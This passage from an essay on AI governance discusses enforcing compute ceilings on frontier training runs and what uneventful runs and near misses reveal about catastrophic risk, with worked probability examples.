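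Larger violations of a ceiling would be harder to hide. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of a research group that considers a global pause feasible accept that nobody may be able to detect one computer training a small model. But they argue that training well beyond current frontier models would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and that the violator would have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else. A ceiling is thus easiest to enforce if risk begins at a threshold above today's largest runs. If the threshold is far below them, or better methods lower it that far, dangerous runs would be small enough to hide easily.

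### What an uneventful run shows

If a sharp threshold certainly lies ahead, each safe increase in compute makes the next one riskier. This can be true even for a developer who doubts that a threshold exists. Suppose the developer gives a 50% chance that there is none, and otherwise thinks it is equally likely to be in any of the four tenfold steps between 10^24 and 10^28 FLOP, and that crossing it would cause immediate disaster. After two safe steps, the chance that there is no threshold rises to 67%, which is a reason to be more optimistic about AI in general. But the chance of disaster in the next step is about 17%, up from 12.5% for the first.

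If risk rises gradually with compute, everyone should expect a period without a catastrophe, so it is weak evidence of how high the risk is. Someone who thinks yearly risks of 4% and 0.4% are equally likely at the current ceiling should still give the higher figure a 49% chance after one year without a catastrophe, and a 41% chance after ten.

Smaller accidents are much more informative. If there are usually 50 serious near misses for every catastrophe, a 4% yearly risk of catastrophe implies about two near misses a year, while a 0.4% risk implies one every five years. A single year with none would lower the probability that the higher figure is right from 50% to about 14%. This works only if people report near misses and these have the same causes as catastrophes. If risk begins at a sharp threshold, there might be no near misses until a training run crosses it.

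Neither kind of evidence fully applies to the next developer's model. A safe run at 10^26 FLOP is evidence about one model, with its particular data, post-training and safeguards. Another company could use the same compute to train a more dangerous one.

A training run that exceeds the ceiling without causing harm can also weaken support for the limit. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, people contributed more when there was a threshold, even an uncertain one, than when there was none, so campaigners might be tempted to present a ceiling as the point where catastrophe begins. If a developer then exceeded it and nothing happened, the public could conclude that the danger was imaginary. This would be less of a problem for supporters who had described the limit from the start as a judgement about acceptable risk.
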